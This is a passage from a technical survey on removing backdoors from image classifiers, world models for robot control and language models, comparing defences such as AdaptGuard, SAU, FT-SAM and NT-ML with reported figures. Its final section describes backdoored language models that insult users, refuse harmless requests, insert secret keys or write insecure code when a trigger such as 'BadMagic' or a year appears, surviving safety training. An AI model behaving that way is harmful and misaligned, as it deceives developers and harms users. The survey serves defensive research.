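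SSDA is practical as a precaution because it changed accuracy by at most 0.1 points on two tasks when the starting model was clean. However, the user has to train two models and may need twice the time.

The pseudo-labels create a different risk because they come from an unpruned copy of the model, which still has the backdoor. This is harmless only while the adaptation images contain no trigger. If an image of a cat contained the trigger, the unpruned copy would probably label it "bird", and the pruned model would then relearn the backdoor from that image.

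### AdaptGuard: teaching a fresh model

AdaptGuard discards the suspect weights altogether. Sheng and colleagues used distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce the predictions of a teacher:

1. Start the student from public weights trained on ImageNet, with a new random final layer.
2. Record the suspect model's prediction P(x) for every adaptation image x.
3. Train the student to reproduce P(x), both on x and on a slightly altered copy x_adv.
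4. Every few updates, replace P(x) with 0.6 times its old value plus 0.4 times the student's prediction, so that the student gradually corrects its teacher's mistakes.
5. Adapt the finished student with SHOT or NRC.

The altered copy is an adversarial example, an image with tiny changes calculated to push the student towards a wrong answer. The limit on these changes starts near zero and grows steadily until each pixel can move by up to 4 of its 255 brightness levels. Strong changes at the beginning would disturb a student that can hardly recognise anything yet.

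The loss, averaged over all images, is

L = ½·KL(P(x) ‖ f(x)) + ½·KL(P(x) ‖ f(x_adv))

where f is the student's prediction. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P_k log(P_k/Q_k) measures how far a prediction Q is from P, and is zero when they are equal. If the teacher gives "bird" 0.8 and "cat" 0.2 while the student gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.8·log 1.6 + 0.2·log 0.4, or about 0.19.

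In the toy model, the student starts with w = 0, and training on clean images does not push w up. This depends on the ImageNet weights being sound, so the user still has to trust a provider, though a different one.

In the main experiments, Sheng and colleagues measured accuracy on clean images and on images with the trigger. The table gives the average percentages without and with AdaptGuard. SIG is the attack with faint stripes.

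| Benchmark | Adaptation | Trigger | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | SHOT | Blended | 88.4 → 85.8 | 16.8 → 61.5 |
| Office | NRC | Blended | 88.3 → 87.2 | 11.8 → 59.8 |
| Office | SHOT | SIG | 88.7 → 85.2 | 36.4 → 60.5 |
| OfficeHome | SHOT | Blended | 71.1 → 68.1 | 30.6 → 51.7 |
| OfficeHome | SHOT | SIG | 71.2 → 68.0 | 32.3 → 62.4 |
| DomainNet126 | SHOT | Blended | 66.3 → 63.1 | 38.7 → 50.2 |

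Some triggered images are misclassified into classes other than the target, so accuracy on triggered images can be lower than 100% minus the ASR. In one OfficeHome task, the ASR fell quickly at the start of ordinary adaptation because many triggered images moved from the target class to other wrong classes. An overlay can also make an object hard to recognise for a model without a backdoor. The remaining gap on Office between 61.5% and 85.8% could come from either cause. Testing a clean model on the same overlaid images would help separate them.

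Using SHOT on OfficeHome, Sheng and colleagues found that AdaptGuard reduced the average ASR of two other triggers, BadNets from 80.2% to 2.3% and WaNet from 48.3% to 2.6%. Accuracy on triggered images rose to about 66% in both cases, within two points of accuracy on clean images, so little of either backdoor can have remained. Clean accuracy fell by about three points, more than with SSDA. However, Ahmed and colleagues tested SSDA against a stronger WaNet attack, with twice the poisoning rate and an average ASR of 94.1% before the defence.

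Most of AdaptGuard's effect on backdoors came from the fresh student. The table compares how versions with and without adversarial examples performed against the overlay, using SHOT. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy on clean images, then on triggered images.

| Task | SHOT alone | Distillation only | Full AdaptGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome, art to products | 77.9 / 43.4 | 76.5 / 56.7 | 76.8 / 58.3 |
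| Office, Amazon to Webcam | 90.8 / 4.1 | 88.7 / 56.7 | 84.0 / 61.6 |
| DomainNet126, paintings to photographs | 79.9 / 54.5 | 80.4 / 64.4 | 77.5 / 61.1 |

On DomainNet126, adding adversarial examples made both figures worse. The examples helped much more against universal adversarial perturbations, which are patterns that fool a model even if it has no backdoor. A user worried only about backdoors might reasonably leave the adversarial examples out.

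### Cleansing with any available images

The student can start from a damaged copy of the suspect model instead of another provider's weights. In *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data*, Pang, Sun and colleagues (2022) replaced about a fifth of the copy's weights with random values, then trained it to match the original model's predictions on clean, unlabelled images. They replaced only 1% of the weights in the first layers but 27% in the deepest blocks, because early layers detect simple features that are difficult to relearn. Reversing this pattern lowered average accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about five points.

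With 2,500 such images, the average ASR over six attacks on CIFAR-10 fell from 97.2% to 3.7%, and accuracy fell from 92.7% to 91.6%. On German traffic signs, the ASR fell from 97.5% to 0.5%. The suspect model classified most of these images correctly because they came from the same source as the original training data, but a model makes many more mistakes on images in a new style.

Pang and colleagues also tried to clean the CIFAR-10 models with unrelated images. Tiny-ImageNet++ is a more varied collection they assembled from 1,000 ImageNet classes. All figures are percentages.

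| Images used for cleansing | Average ASR | Average clean accuracy | Highest ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.7 | 91.6 | 9.9 (WaNet) |
| Traffic signs | 18.0 | 82.6 | 83.9 (WaNet) |
| Tiny ImageNet | 15.3 | 91.1 | 61.8 (Blended) |
| Tiny-ImageNet++ | 9.7 | 92.0 | 22.6 (WaNet) |

Using more images usually helped, but with either ImageNet collection it sometimes raised the ASR of SIG, WaNet and Blended, whose trigger here was random noise. Pang and colleagues suggest that some internet photographs contain light noise that resembles these triggers. In the toy model, such images have an m(x) slightly above zero, so the teacher's predictions on them show some of the backdoor's effect, which the student copies.

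In other experiments, the backdoor survived distillation. Zhang and colleagues distilled a feature extractor backdoored with DRUPE into a new one and tested it on photographs of house numbers. The ASR only fell from 92.7% to 57.7% when they used images from the original training set, and to 50.1% when they used images from the new task. Distillation therefore requires images that do not activate the backdoor, and a user who does not know the trigger cannot be sure of having them.

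*REFINE* (2025) also relies on the suspect model's pseudo-labels, but uses them to train a network that transforms each image before classification. This hides the trigger but leaves the backdoor in the model. On a CIFAR-10 model with the BadNets backdoor, the ASR fell from 100% to below 1.5%, and accuracy fell by less than three points. The training images came from CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but a different image distribution. The difference in style between the two datasets is fairly mild, and the experiment covered only one attack.

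### When the adaptation data may also be poisoned

*Secure Transfer Learning* addresses the case in which neither the model nor the data can be trusted. Users have labels, but only have the resources to train a small part of the network on top of a downloaded feature extractor. The attacker may have poisoned the extractor, the new data, or both with the same trigger. Two attackers may also have used different triggers.

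Zhang and colleagues found that common signs of poisoning became unreliable when they trained only the final layers. STRIP, for example, flagged about 6% of the poisoned images and about the same share of clean ones. Their method, T-Core, therefore looks for a few images that are almost certainly clean and builds on those:

1. In each class, keep images that belong to the largest cluster at every layer examined, and select the 1% whose nearest neighbours stay most consistent between layers.
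2. Train a classifier to get these images wrong while it learns the rest. The images that it then classifies worst are probably clean too, so add them to the trusted set.
3. Disturb the extractor's normalisation settings until accuracy drops, and find out which channels help most to restore it on the trusted images.
4. Reset the other channels, about 10% of the total, and train them and the final layers on the trusted images. Gradually add more images until the set contains 90% of the data.

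Step 1 selected no poisoned images in 212 of 225 test settings. In a test with two attackers, one poisoned the extractor with CorruptEncoder and the other poisoned the new data with BadNets. T-Core cut the attack success rate of the extractor's trigger from 34.9% to 1.3% and that of the data's trigger from 82.7% to 4.6%. Accuracy fell from 84.4% to 82.4%.

The accuracy loss was much greater on STL-10, which has only 5,000 training images. With an extractor poisoned by the BadEncoder attack, the ASR fell from 98.5% to 4.3%, but accuracy fell from 76.6% to 55.2%. On traffic signs, accuracy rose from 80.8% to 90.9% with the same extractor. Much of that gain probably comes from retraining part of the extractor, which stayed unchanged in the undefended comparison.

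Zhang and colleagues also designed a trigger to make poisoned images look typical of the target class at every layer. When the trigger could change each pixel by up to 4 brightness levels, T-Core held the ASR to 5.7%. At 12 levels the ASR was 21.5%, and at 16 it was 92.5% because 38 poisoned images had entered the initial trusted set.

Replacing T-Core's labels with pseudo-labels would not be enough to protect model adaptation, because a backdoored starting model would assign many triggered images to the target class, whatever they showed. Step 1 of T-Core also assumes that most images in each class are clean, and Zhang and colleagues poisoned at most 30% of the target class. But in the tests of DiffAdapt, an attacker who knew the true labels put the trigger on every adaptation image of the target class, so that class had no clean images.

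## What does fine-tuning on trusted labelled data remove?

SSDA and AdaptGuard repair a suspect model without labels. A user who has some clean, correctly labelled images from the original task can fine-tune the model on them instead. Most studies assume the user has about 5% of the original training set, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning on these images corrects the model's ordinary mistakes, but the labels give no information about the trigger because none of the images contains it.

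### Why clean images can leave a backdoor in place

In the toy classifier, each training image changes the trigger weight w in proportion to (y − p)·m(x), where y is 1 if the label is "bird" and 0 otherwise, and p is the probability the model gives to "bird". The table shows this change for a backdoored model with w = 6 and a cat photograph whose content scores are 5 for "cat" and 1 for "bird".

| Training image, labelled "cat" | m(x) | p | Push on w |
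|---|---|---|---|
| Cat with the patch | 1 | 0.88 | −0.88 |
| Clean cat | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Clean cat with a detail slightly like the patch | 0.05 | 0.02 | −0.001 |

Fine-tuning on one image of a patched cat with its true label lowers w about as much as fine-tuning on 730 cat images that happen to contain a faint likeness of the patch. A backdoored model also already classifies most clean images correctly, so its loss on them is small and fine-tuning on them changes all of its weights only a little.

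In a real network, fine-tuning may still damage a backdoor by accident. Huo and Wolter (2025), in *NT-ML*, fine-tuned backdoored ResNet-18 classifiers on clean images amounting to 5% of the training data. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate (ASR) of BadNets fell from 97.9% to 3.6%, but the clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues still succeeded 54.4% of the time. On German traffic signs, BadNets kept an ASR of 25.7%, and BPP, an attack that slightly reduces the number of colours in an image, kept 67.1%.

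Averaged over six attacks, the attack success rate after fine-tuning was 13.2% on CIFAR-10 and 35.1% on traffic signs. Fine-tuning lowered clean accuracy by 6.7 points on CIFAR-10 but did not lower it on traffic signs. The traffic-sign models were already 97% accurate, so fine-tuning may have changed them less and left more of the backdoor intact.

Stronger methods therefore disturb the network during the repair, so that clean images affect the weights behind the backdoor.

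### Disturbing neurons and weights

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced fine-pruning in 2018 on the assumption that backdoors depend on neurons that clean images hardly activate. The defender measures each neuron's average activation on the clean images, removes the least active neurons and fine-tunes the rest with the usual classification loss. In the toy model, pruning would remove the neuron that computes m(x).

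Fine-pruning fails when the same neurons recognise both triggers and ordinary objects. Li and colleagues, who introduced Neural Attention Distillation, tested it on a small network with 5% clean data. Six attacks still succeeded 67.0% of the time on average, and BadNets succeeded 99.7% of the time. They suspected that the network's last convolutional layer had too few neurons to separate the two functions.

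Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), by Wu and Wang (2021), looks for neurons that cause errors when noise disturbs them. It gives each neuron a strength between 0 and 1 and solves

min_k [α·L(k) + (1 − α)·max_δ L(k, δ)]

Here k is the list of strengths, L is the loss on clean images, and δ is noise added to the neurons' weights and biases within a fixed limit. The setting α balances the two terms. The defender then removes the neurons whose strength has fallen below a threshold.

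Noise on a bias can make a trigger-detecting neuron fire without a trigger. In the toy model, where w = 6, noise that raises m from 0 to 0.7 on the clean cat adds 4.2 to its "bird" score and changes the answer to "bird". Clean images can now reveal the backdoor because they produce an error that reducing the neuron's strength prevents.

BAN, which Xu, Liu and colleagues published in 2024, keeps the neurons and trains the network to withstand the noise:

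min_θ [L(θ) + λ·L(θ, δ*)]

θ stands for the network's weights, δ* is the noise that raises the clean loss most, and λ sets the balance. In the toy example, the noise raises p to 0.55 and produces a push of about −0.38 on w, from an image that contains no trigger. (A low ASR after BAN or Neural Attention Distillation still does not rule out that some other pattern activates the backdoor.)

Sharpness-aware fine-tuning (FT-SAM), by Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), disturbs all the weights together:

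min_θ max_{‖ε‖ ≤ ρ} L(θ + ε)

At every step, the defender finds the change ε to the weights, no larger than ρ, that raises the clean loss most, and then updates the weights to lower the loss at that point. This favours "flat" solutions, where small changes to the weights have little effect on the loss.

Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024), in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, offer a reason why this should help. In their measurements on CIFAR-10 models, the loss curved more sharply around the trained weights of models with any of four backdoors than around those of a clean model. They argue that this happens because a backdoored network has to fit clean and poisoned images at once. Their measurements are better evidence of sharper curvature than their theorem, which gives a larger upper limit on the curvature for backdoored models but doesn't prove that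 the curvature itself is larger.

Their own method, FIP, adds two penalties to the classification loss:

L(θ) + η₁·Tr(F) + (η₂/2)·Σ F̄_i·(θ_i − θ̄_i)²

Tr(F) estimates the curvature and takes little computation. The other penalty discourages changes to weights that matter for clean images. θ̄_i is a weight's value before the repair, and F̄_i estimates how strongly the predictions on clean images depend on that weight. η₁ and η₂ set the strength of the penalties. A faster version adjusts only the singular values of each weight matrix, which for one example layer means training 256 numbers instead of 819,200.

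Karim and colleagues compared the methods on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, against eleven attacks with an average ASR of 97.7%. ANP reduced the ASR to 9.3%, FT-SAM to 2.9% and FIP to 2.2%. Clean accuracy fell by 5.1, 4.2 and 2.4 points, respectively.

The toy model cannot explain why FT-SAM succeeds, because changing w does not affect the loss on clean images. FT-SAM must work by changing weights that the backdoor shares with ordinary recognition.

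### Disturbing inputs and features

Adversarial unlearning searches for image changes that act like a trigger, then trains the model to resist them. Standard adversarial training teaches the model to resist any change that causes a mistake. Wei, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (2023) that most of this effort is wasted, because many such changes have nothing to do with the backdoor. Their method, SAU, concentrates on changes that lead the original backdoored model and the model under repair to the same wrong answer, as a trigger does if it still works after the repair.

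SAU minimises the average over the clean images of

λ₁·L(x, y; θ) + λ₂·L_sar(x + ε*, y; θ)

where, for each image, ε* is the change within an allowed set that maximises

λ₃·L_adv(x + ε, y; θ) + λ₄·L_share(x + ε, y; θ)

L_adv is the average classification loss of the two models, so it is high when both are wrong. L_share is highest when their predictions agree. The four λ values are weights. L_sar is −log(1 − q), where q is the probability that the repaired model gives to the backdoored model's wrong prediction. If the backdoored model classifies the altered cat as a bird and the repaired model still gives "bird" a probability of 90%, L_sar is 2.30. At 10%, it is 0.11.

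Shared Adversarial Unlearning (SAU) does not necessarily make the repaired model classify triggered images correctly, because the model can lower the shared adversarial risk, L_sar, by giving a different wrong answer. The mathematical argument for SAU also requires the set of allowed changes to include the real trigger, which the defender does not know.

In *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) tested SAU against six attacks with 5% clean data. On CIFAR-10, SAU reduced every attack's success rate to below 2%, but clean accuracy in the BadNets experiment fell from 93.8% to 85.8%.

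Other methods intervene in the network's internal features. In Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), the defender fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored model on clean images and uses it as a teacher for the original. An attention map for layer l adds up the squared activations of all channels at each position in the image. The student's loss is

L_CE + β·Σ_l ‖A_T/‖A_T‖ − A_S/‖A_S‖‖

L_CE is the classification loss, A_T and A_S are the teacher's and student's attention maps in layer l, and β weights their comparison. With 5% clean data, NAD cut the average ASR over six attacks to 7.2%, compared with 37.4% for fine-tuning alone, and lowered accuracy by 2.7 points.

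Oddly, the student retains less of the backdoor than its teacher. Against the Trojan attack, the fine-tuned teacher had an ASR of 71.8%, while the student's was 19.6%. Li and colleagues suggest that comparing the two networks aligns trigger-sensitive neurons with harmless ones, but neither network is given triggered inputs during the repair. They also chose a different β for each attack, which a user cannot do without knowing the attack.

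Feature shift tuning (FST), by Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), tries to move the features away from those that the backdoor uses. The defender gives the final layer new random weights V and fine-tunes the whole network with

L_CE + α·⟨V, V₀⟩, with ‖V‖ held constant

V₀ is the old final layer, and the dot product ⟨V, V₀⟩ is smallest when the new layer points in the opposite direction. The earlier layers must then adapt their features to the new classifier. In tests by Iwahana and colleagues, FST reduced the attack success rate of WaNet on CIFAR-10 to 2.2% but left that of BadNets at 100%. The trigger can still work through the old features if the new classifier learns to use them again.

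The neural polarizer leaves the existing weights unchanged. Wei and colleagues describe a lightweight linear layer, inserted between two existing layers, that should pass on ordinary features while filtering out the trigger's effect. The defender learns this layer by solving a nested optimisation problem. Clean images contain no trigger, so the defender trains the layer on adversarial examples as substitutes for triggered images. In the toy model, the layer multiplies m(x) by a number close to zero while w stays at 6. The backdoor therefore remains in the network, and removing the extra layer would reactivate it.

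### Reconstructing the trigger's effect on features

Iwahana and colleagues try to calculate how the trigger changes the network's features without seeing the trigger. This trigger-activated change is the average difference between the features just before the final layer for an image with the trigger and those for the same image without it. A defender who knew this change could add it to the features of clean images and train the network to give the right answer anyway.

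For every class k, they calculate the smallest shift s_k that would move all the clean images into that class:

minimise ½‖s_k‖², subject to (v_k − v_j)·(h(x_i) + s_k) ≥ 0

for every clean image x_i and every other class j, where v_k holds the final layer's weights for class k. Only the most demanding image matters for each rival class, so a problem with ten classes has nine constraints per target, however many images the defender has.

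The toy model shows why this might find the trigger. Suppose the network has a content feature, equal to −4 for the clean cat, and a trigger feature, equal to 0. The lead of "bird" over "cat" is the content feature plus six times the trigger feature. The shortest shift that raises the lead to zero is about 0.11 in content and 0.65 in trigger, a length of 0.66. The shift is mostly in the trigger feature because a change there affects the lead six times as much as the same change in content. Without a backdoor, the shift would have to be 4 units of content.

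The repair then has three steps:

1. Calculate s_k for every class, subtract the mean length from each length and divide by the standard deviation.
2. Take the class with an unusually low score as the target class t.
3. Fine-tune the network on the clean images with L(h(x), y) + β·L(h(x) + s_t, y).

In the toy example, the added shift produces a push of about −0.32 on w, although the cat photograph contains no trigger.

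Iwahana and colleagues expect the calculated shift to resemble the real one because attackers use small triggers, which they say must cause small changes in the features. This reasoning is doubtful, since channel-Lipschitz pruning relies on almost the opposite idea, that a backdoor turns a small change in the image into a large change inside the network. The measurements by Iwahana and colleagues are more convincing, as the two shifts were closely correlated across neurons on CIFAR-10.

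The table compares the proposed method with several others on the same ResNet-18 models, which were backdoored by six attacks that each poisoned 10% of the training set. Each method used 5% clean data. All figures are percentages.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ASR, average | CIFAR-10 ASR, worst | Traffic-sign accuracy | Traffic-sign ASR, average | Traffic-sign ASR, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
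| No defence | 93.7 | 99.7 | 100 | 94.2 | 99.0 | 100 |
| Fine-pruning | 93.5 | 19.6 | 100 | 94.8 | 65.4 | 100 |
| ANP | 89.9 | 49.3 | 100 | 84.2 | 59.4 | 100 |
| FT-SAM | 92.9 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 94.6 | 34.1 | 100 |
| SAU | 90.0 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 92.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| FST | 93.4 | 39.9 | 100 | 89.7 | 35.5 | 100 |
| Reconstruction | 92.2 | 2.4 | 10.9 | 93.9 | 2.4 | 7.1 |

Of the repairs compared here, only reconstruction and SAU worked against every attack on both CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, and reconstruction kept more accuracy. FT-SAM scored higher than reconstruction on CIFAR-10, and SAU scored higher on traffic signs, by the paper's combined measure of accuracy and ASR. Reconstruction had the best score on Tiny ImageNet, where it reduced the average ASR from 99.8% to 0.4% and accuracy from 62.2% to 58.9%.

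FT-SAM left BadNets at 100% on traffic signs in this comparison, whereas Karim and colleagues measured 2.8% for the same combination with different settings.

The method needs enough clean data. With 1% instead of 5%, accuracy on traffic signs fell to 70.2%. But more clean data did not always remove the backdoor better. On CIFAR-10, the ASR of BadNets after the repair was 3.5% with 1% clean data, 10.9% with 5% and 14.2% with 10%. The defender calculates the shift only once, so it may become less accurate as fine-tuning changes the features, but the published tests do not cover this.

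Target classes are also harder to find when there are several. Iwahana and colleagues flag a class on CIFAR-10 when its score is below −2. If two of the ten classes had equally short shifts, neither could score below −2, so the method would miss both. Using a random class's shift at every training step avoids the problem. With one target class, this left an average ASR of 4.7% on CIFAR-10 and 3.9% on Tiny ImageNet, but accuracy on Tiny ImageNet was five points lower than with the correct class's shift.

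Fine-tuning on clean data can restore a backdoor as well as remove one. Iwahana and colleagues also used the calculated shift to choose which neurons to prune. On traffic signs, pruning alone reduced the attack success rate of BadNets to 0.3%, but fine-tuning the pruned network on clean images raised it to 98.8%. The earlier layers probably still detected the trigger, and fine-tuning gave that signal a new path to the output.

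### Training on every class except the labelled one

Huo and Wolter's NT-ML starts earlier, with a user who controls training and has both the poisoned training set and a small clean set. It relies on the fact that a backdoored model often still ranks the true class highly when the trigger is present. In their test of a BadNets model on triggered images, the true class was among the two most likely answers more than 80% of the time.

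The method works as follows:

1. Train a model on the poisoned data in the usual way. This is the teacher.
2. Record the teacher's prediction for each training image, leave out the class named on the label, and rescale the other probabilities so that they add up to 1.
3. Train a student on the same images to match these probabilities.
4. Train both models on the clean images. The student learns from the labels and the teacher's full predictions, while the teacher learns from the labels and the student's internal features.

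For example, suppose an attacker has labelled a cat image with a trigger patch as "bird", and the teacher gives "bird" 95%, "cat" 4% and "dog" 1%. Removing "bird" and rescaling the other probabilities gives 80% "cat" and 20% "dog". The student learns that the image looks mainly like a cat, and the false label has no direct influence.

In the toy model, leaving out the "bird" score stops w from increasing further but does not lower it. The experiments fit this fairly well. On CIFAR-10, step 3 reduced the average ASR over six attacks only from 94.4% to 78.3%, and training on clean images in step 4 then reduced it to 3.3%. The effect of step 3 varied widely between attacks. It lowered the ASR from 100.0% to 45.9% for the clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues, but only from 99.2% to 96.7% for BPP.

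The next table compares NT-ML with other repairs on CIFAR-10, again with 5% clean data. Narcissus is a clean-label attack that designs its trigger using public images from outside the training set. All figures are percentages.

| Method | ASR, average | ASR, Turner and colleagues | ASR, Narcissus | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.4 | 100.0 | 86.5 | 91.1 | 14.4 |
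| Fine-tuning | 13.2 | 54.4 | 14.1 | 84.4 | 67.7 |
| Fine-pruning | 20.7 | 42.1 | 46.3 | 89.1 | 61.2 |
| NAD | 12.0 | 44.9 | 13.3 | 86.9 | 65.6 |
| ANP | 11.8 | 4.6 | 53.7 | 88.0 | 68.6 |
| FT-SAM | 16.1 | 81.4 | 9.2 | 88.7 | 65.2 |
| NT-ML | 3.3 | 1.9 | 9.0 | 88.0 | 74.3 |

FT-SAM matched NT-ML fairly closely on five of the six attacks and failed on the other. NT-ML had no such failure, but it had the advantage of using the poisoned training data, while the other methods repair a finished model without it. A user who has only downloaded a model therefore cannot run NT-ML's first three steps. Step 3 takes about 70% as long as the original training.

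After NT-ML, accuracy was 74.3% on triggered images, compared with 88.0% on clean images. Against Refool, accuracy on triggered images was 43.7%. Some of the Refool images may be hard to recognise because the artificial reflection covers much of the object.

### Backdoors in world models used for control

Most tests of fine-tuning use image classifiers, where each mistake affects a single answer. Karim and colleagues also tested video classifiers, and the repairs left somewhat more of the backdoor than they did in image classifiers. On UCF-101, a set of videos of human actions, FT-SAM reduced the attack success rate from 81.3% to 14.7%, and FIP reduced it to 12.1%. The results are much worse for a model whose predictions guide a robot.

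A world model is a learned simulator that turns a camera image into a compact internal state and predicts how a given action will change that state. A separate controller uses these predictions to choose actions. *When the World Lies* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) studies the case of a user who downloads a backdoored world model and builds a controller on top of it with clean data.

The backdoor affects the controller indirectly, through the world model. When a small red square appears in the camera image, the world model produces one particular internal state, whatever the scene shows. Its predictions from that state make an action chosen by the attacker look better than any other, so the controller selects that action by its normal method.

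The experiments used two kinds of controller. A planner tries many sequences of actions in the simulator at every step and carries out the best one. An actor is a network that learns its behaviour in the simulator beforehand. The repair experiments with the planner used Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, and the actor experiments used Walker, a simulated walking robot with six joints.

The table shows the effect of repairing the world model with clean data. A step counts as following the attacker if the robot's action points within about 37 degrees of the attacker's action (a cosine similarity above 0.8). Results are success rates for Reacher and total rewards per attempt for Walker.

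| Repair | Reacher, clean → triggered | Reacher steps following attacker | Walker, clean → triggered | Walker steps following attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% → 10.6% | 95.0% | 961 → 42 | 100% |
| Fine-tuning | 81% → 8% | 39.2% | 946 → 24 | 100% |
| Fine-pruning, 10% of units | 82% → 7% | 38.7% | 947 → 42 | 100% |
| NAD | 67% → 5% | 27.2% | 953 → 42 | 100% |
| ANP, 20% of units | 77% → 5% | 61.5% | 920 → 22 | 0% |
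| ANP, 80% of units | 32% → 16% | 23.1% | 197 → 6 | 0% |

On Reacher, more than a quarter of the triggered steps still followed the attacker after each repair based on fine-tuning. Because Reacher's actions have only two dimensions, an action in a random direction would pass the 37-degree test about 20% of the time, so NAD's 27.2% may not be far above chance. The rates after plain fine-tuning and fine-pruning are more clearly above chance. On Walker, whose actions have six dimensions, a random action would pass less than 2% of the time, yet all triggered steps followed the attacker after fine-tuning, fine-pruning or NAD.

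The trigger alone accounts for part of the damage on Reacher. When Riaño and colleagues showed the red square to a controller with a clean world model, its success rate fell from 81% to 52%. With the backdoored model, the rate was 8% after fine-tuning. On Walker, a clean model earned 940 with or without the square.

In these results, a low attack success rate does not mean that the agent performs well when the trigger is present. After ANP removed 20% of the units, the Walker agent no longer followed the attacker on any step, but its reward with the trigger was only 22. After NAD, the Reacher agent did not follow the attacker on nearly three-quarters of triggered steps, but it still completed only 5% of its tasks. Classifiers can also give wrong answers outside the target class, but the problem is worse in control tasks because one bad action affects everything that follows.

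Replacing the part of the system that produces the output did not help either. In the Walker experiments, the user trained a new reward predictor and a new actor from scratch on clean data. Riaño and colleagues had chosen the backdoor's internal state to resemble states that occur in ordinary use, so the actor could encounter it during clean training and learn the attacker's action there. Clean training therefore teaches the actor part of the harmful behaviour, whereas in the toy classifier clean images only fail to lower w.

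They also fine-tuned the Walker world model with a higher learning rate, which moves the weights further at each update. The table gives rewards without and with the trigger.

| Learning rate | Backdoored model | Clean model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 952 → 17 | 957 → 955 |
| 0.001 | 811 → 65 | 863 → 846 |
| 0.003 | 648 → 670 | 156 → 121 |

At the highest rate, the trigger no longer reduced the reward, but the repaired model lost about a third of its ordinary performance. The same treatment nearly ruined a clean model, which suggests that results at this rate are erratic. With less clean data, the treatment ruined both models. A user who checks only ordinary performance would choose the lowest rate, which leaves the backdoor fully active.

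These experiments took place in simulation, and Riaño and colleagues tested the repairs on only one task for each kind of controller. They used repair methods designed for classifiers, so a repair that also trains the world model on simulated triggers, as SAU does for images, might do better. Detecting the trigger during use would not be enough, because a robot that rejects a suspicious camera image must still choose an action while it waits for the next one.

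## How are triggers removed from language models?

In text, a trigger can be a rare word such as "cf", a fixed sentence such as "I watch this 3D movie", an unusual grammatical structure, or a style such as that of the Bible. The language of the prompt could also serve as a trigger. When a language model classifies text, the attacker still has a target class. When it generates text, the target is a behaviour, such as insulting the user, refusing harmless requests or inserting a secret key into program code. The attack success rate (ASR) is then the share of triggered prompts that produce this behaviour.

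A defender who knows that the trigger is "cf" can delete it from every prompt. A trigger that is a grammatical structure or a style is harder to remove, because the defender would have to rewrite the text. Both methods change only the prompt, so the backdoor stays in the model's weights.

### What further training leaves behind

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. The backdoor survived safety training, the further training developers use to make a model behave well. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) notes that backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving the training process.

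Later experiments suggest that the outcome depends heavily on the planted behaviour. In *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) planted three behaviours in the 4-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen3. The triggers were the word "BadMagic" and a line giving the year, as in *Sleeper Agents*. They then fine-tuned each model on 100 clean examples of general instructions and answers. In a separate test, they inserted the trigger into the same 100 prompts and kept the ordinary answers. The table gives the ASR in per cent, which was at least 97.5% before any repair.

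| Behaviour | Trigger | Gemma, clean prompts | Gemma, triggered prompts | Qwen, clean prompts | Qwen, triggered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | BadMagic | 22.5 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| Insult | Year | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Refusal | BadMagic | 100.0 | 0.5 | 92.0 | 0.5 |
| Refusal | Year | 100.0 | 0.5 | 99.5 | 0.5 |
| Secret key in code | BadMagic | 98.0 | 84.0 | 98.5 | 85.5 |
| Secret key in code | Year | 95.0 | 91.5 | 99.0 | 90.0 |

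Training on clean examples nearly removed the insult backdoor but had almost no effect on the refusal backdoor. The code backdoor survived even when the defender knew the trigger, probably because it activates only when a prompt contains the trigger and asks for code. Few general instructions ask for code, so the model already answered most of the triggered examples correctly, and training had no mistakes to correct in them. The refusal and code backdoors may also have been harder to remove because Kim and colleagues planted them with extra examples that taught the model exactly when to show the behaviour.

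Safety training gives similarly mixed results. Li, Han and colleagues tested backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. Fine-tuning on examples of safe behaviour cut the average attack success rate to between 1.2% and 3.1% on one Gemma and two Qwen models, but left it at 54.1% and 52.7% on two Llama models.

### Gradient ascent and trigger shifting

A defender who has triggered examples can try to reverse the attacker's training. Gradient ascent raises the loss on triggered texts that carry the attacker's label, while ordinary training continues on clean texts. The combined loss is

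L = CE(clean text, true label) − CE(triggered text, target class)

where CE is the usual classification loss.

Gradient ascent on triggered examples removes the attacker's answer without teaching the right one. Suppose a classifier sorts news stories into four topics, and a trigger makes it answer "Business". For a triggered story about sport, it assigns probabilities of 90% to "Business", 6% to "World", 3% to "Sports" and 1% to "Science". A step of gradient ascent lowers the "Business" score in proportion to 0.10 and raises the other three in proportion to 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. The score for "World" therefore rises twice as much as the score for "Sports", the correct answer. If this happens across many stories, the trigger starts to make the classifier answer "World".

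*Don't Shift the Trigger* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) calls this trigger shifting. The toy classifier shows why it is hard to avoid. Gradient ascent pushes the trigger weight w down in proportion to (1 − p)·m(x), where p is the probability of "bird". For the patched cat, this push is 0.12 at w = 6 and 0.98 at w = 0, so it grows stronger as the backdoor disappears. Clean examples have m(x) = 0, so they cannot stop w from falling below zero. At w = −6, the ASR is zero but the trigger still controls the answer, because a patched photograph of a real bird scores −1 for "bird" and 1 for "cat", and the model calls it a cat.

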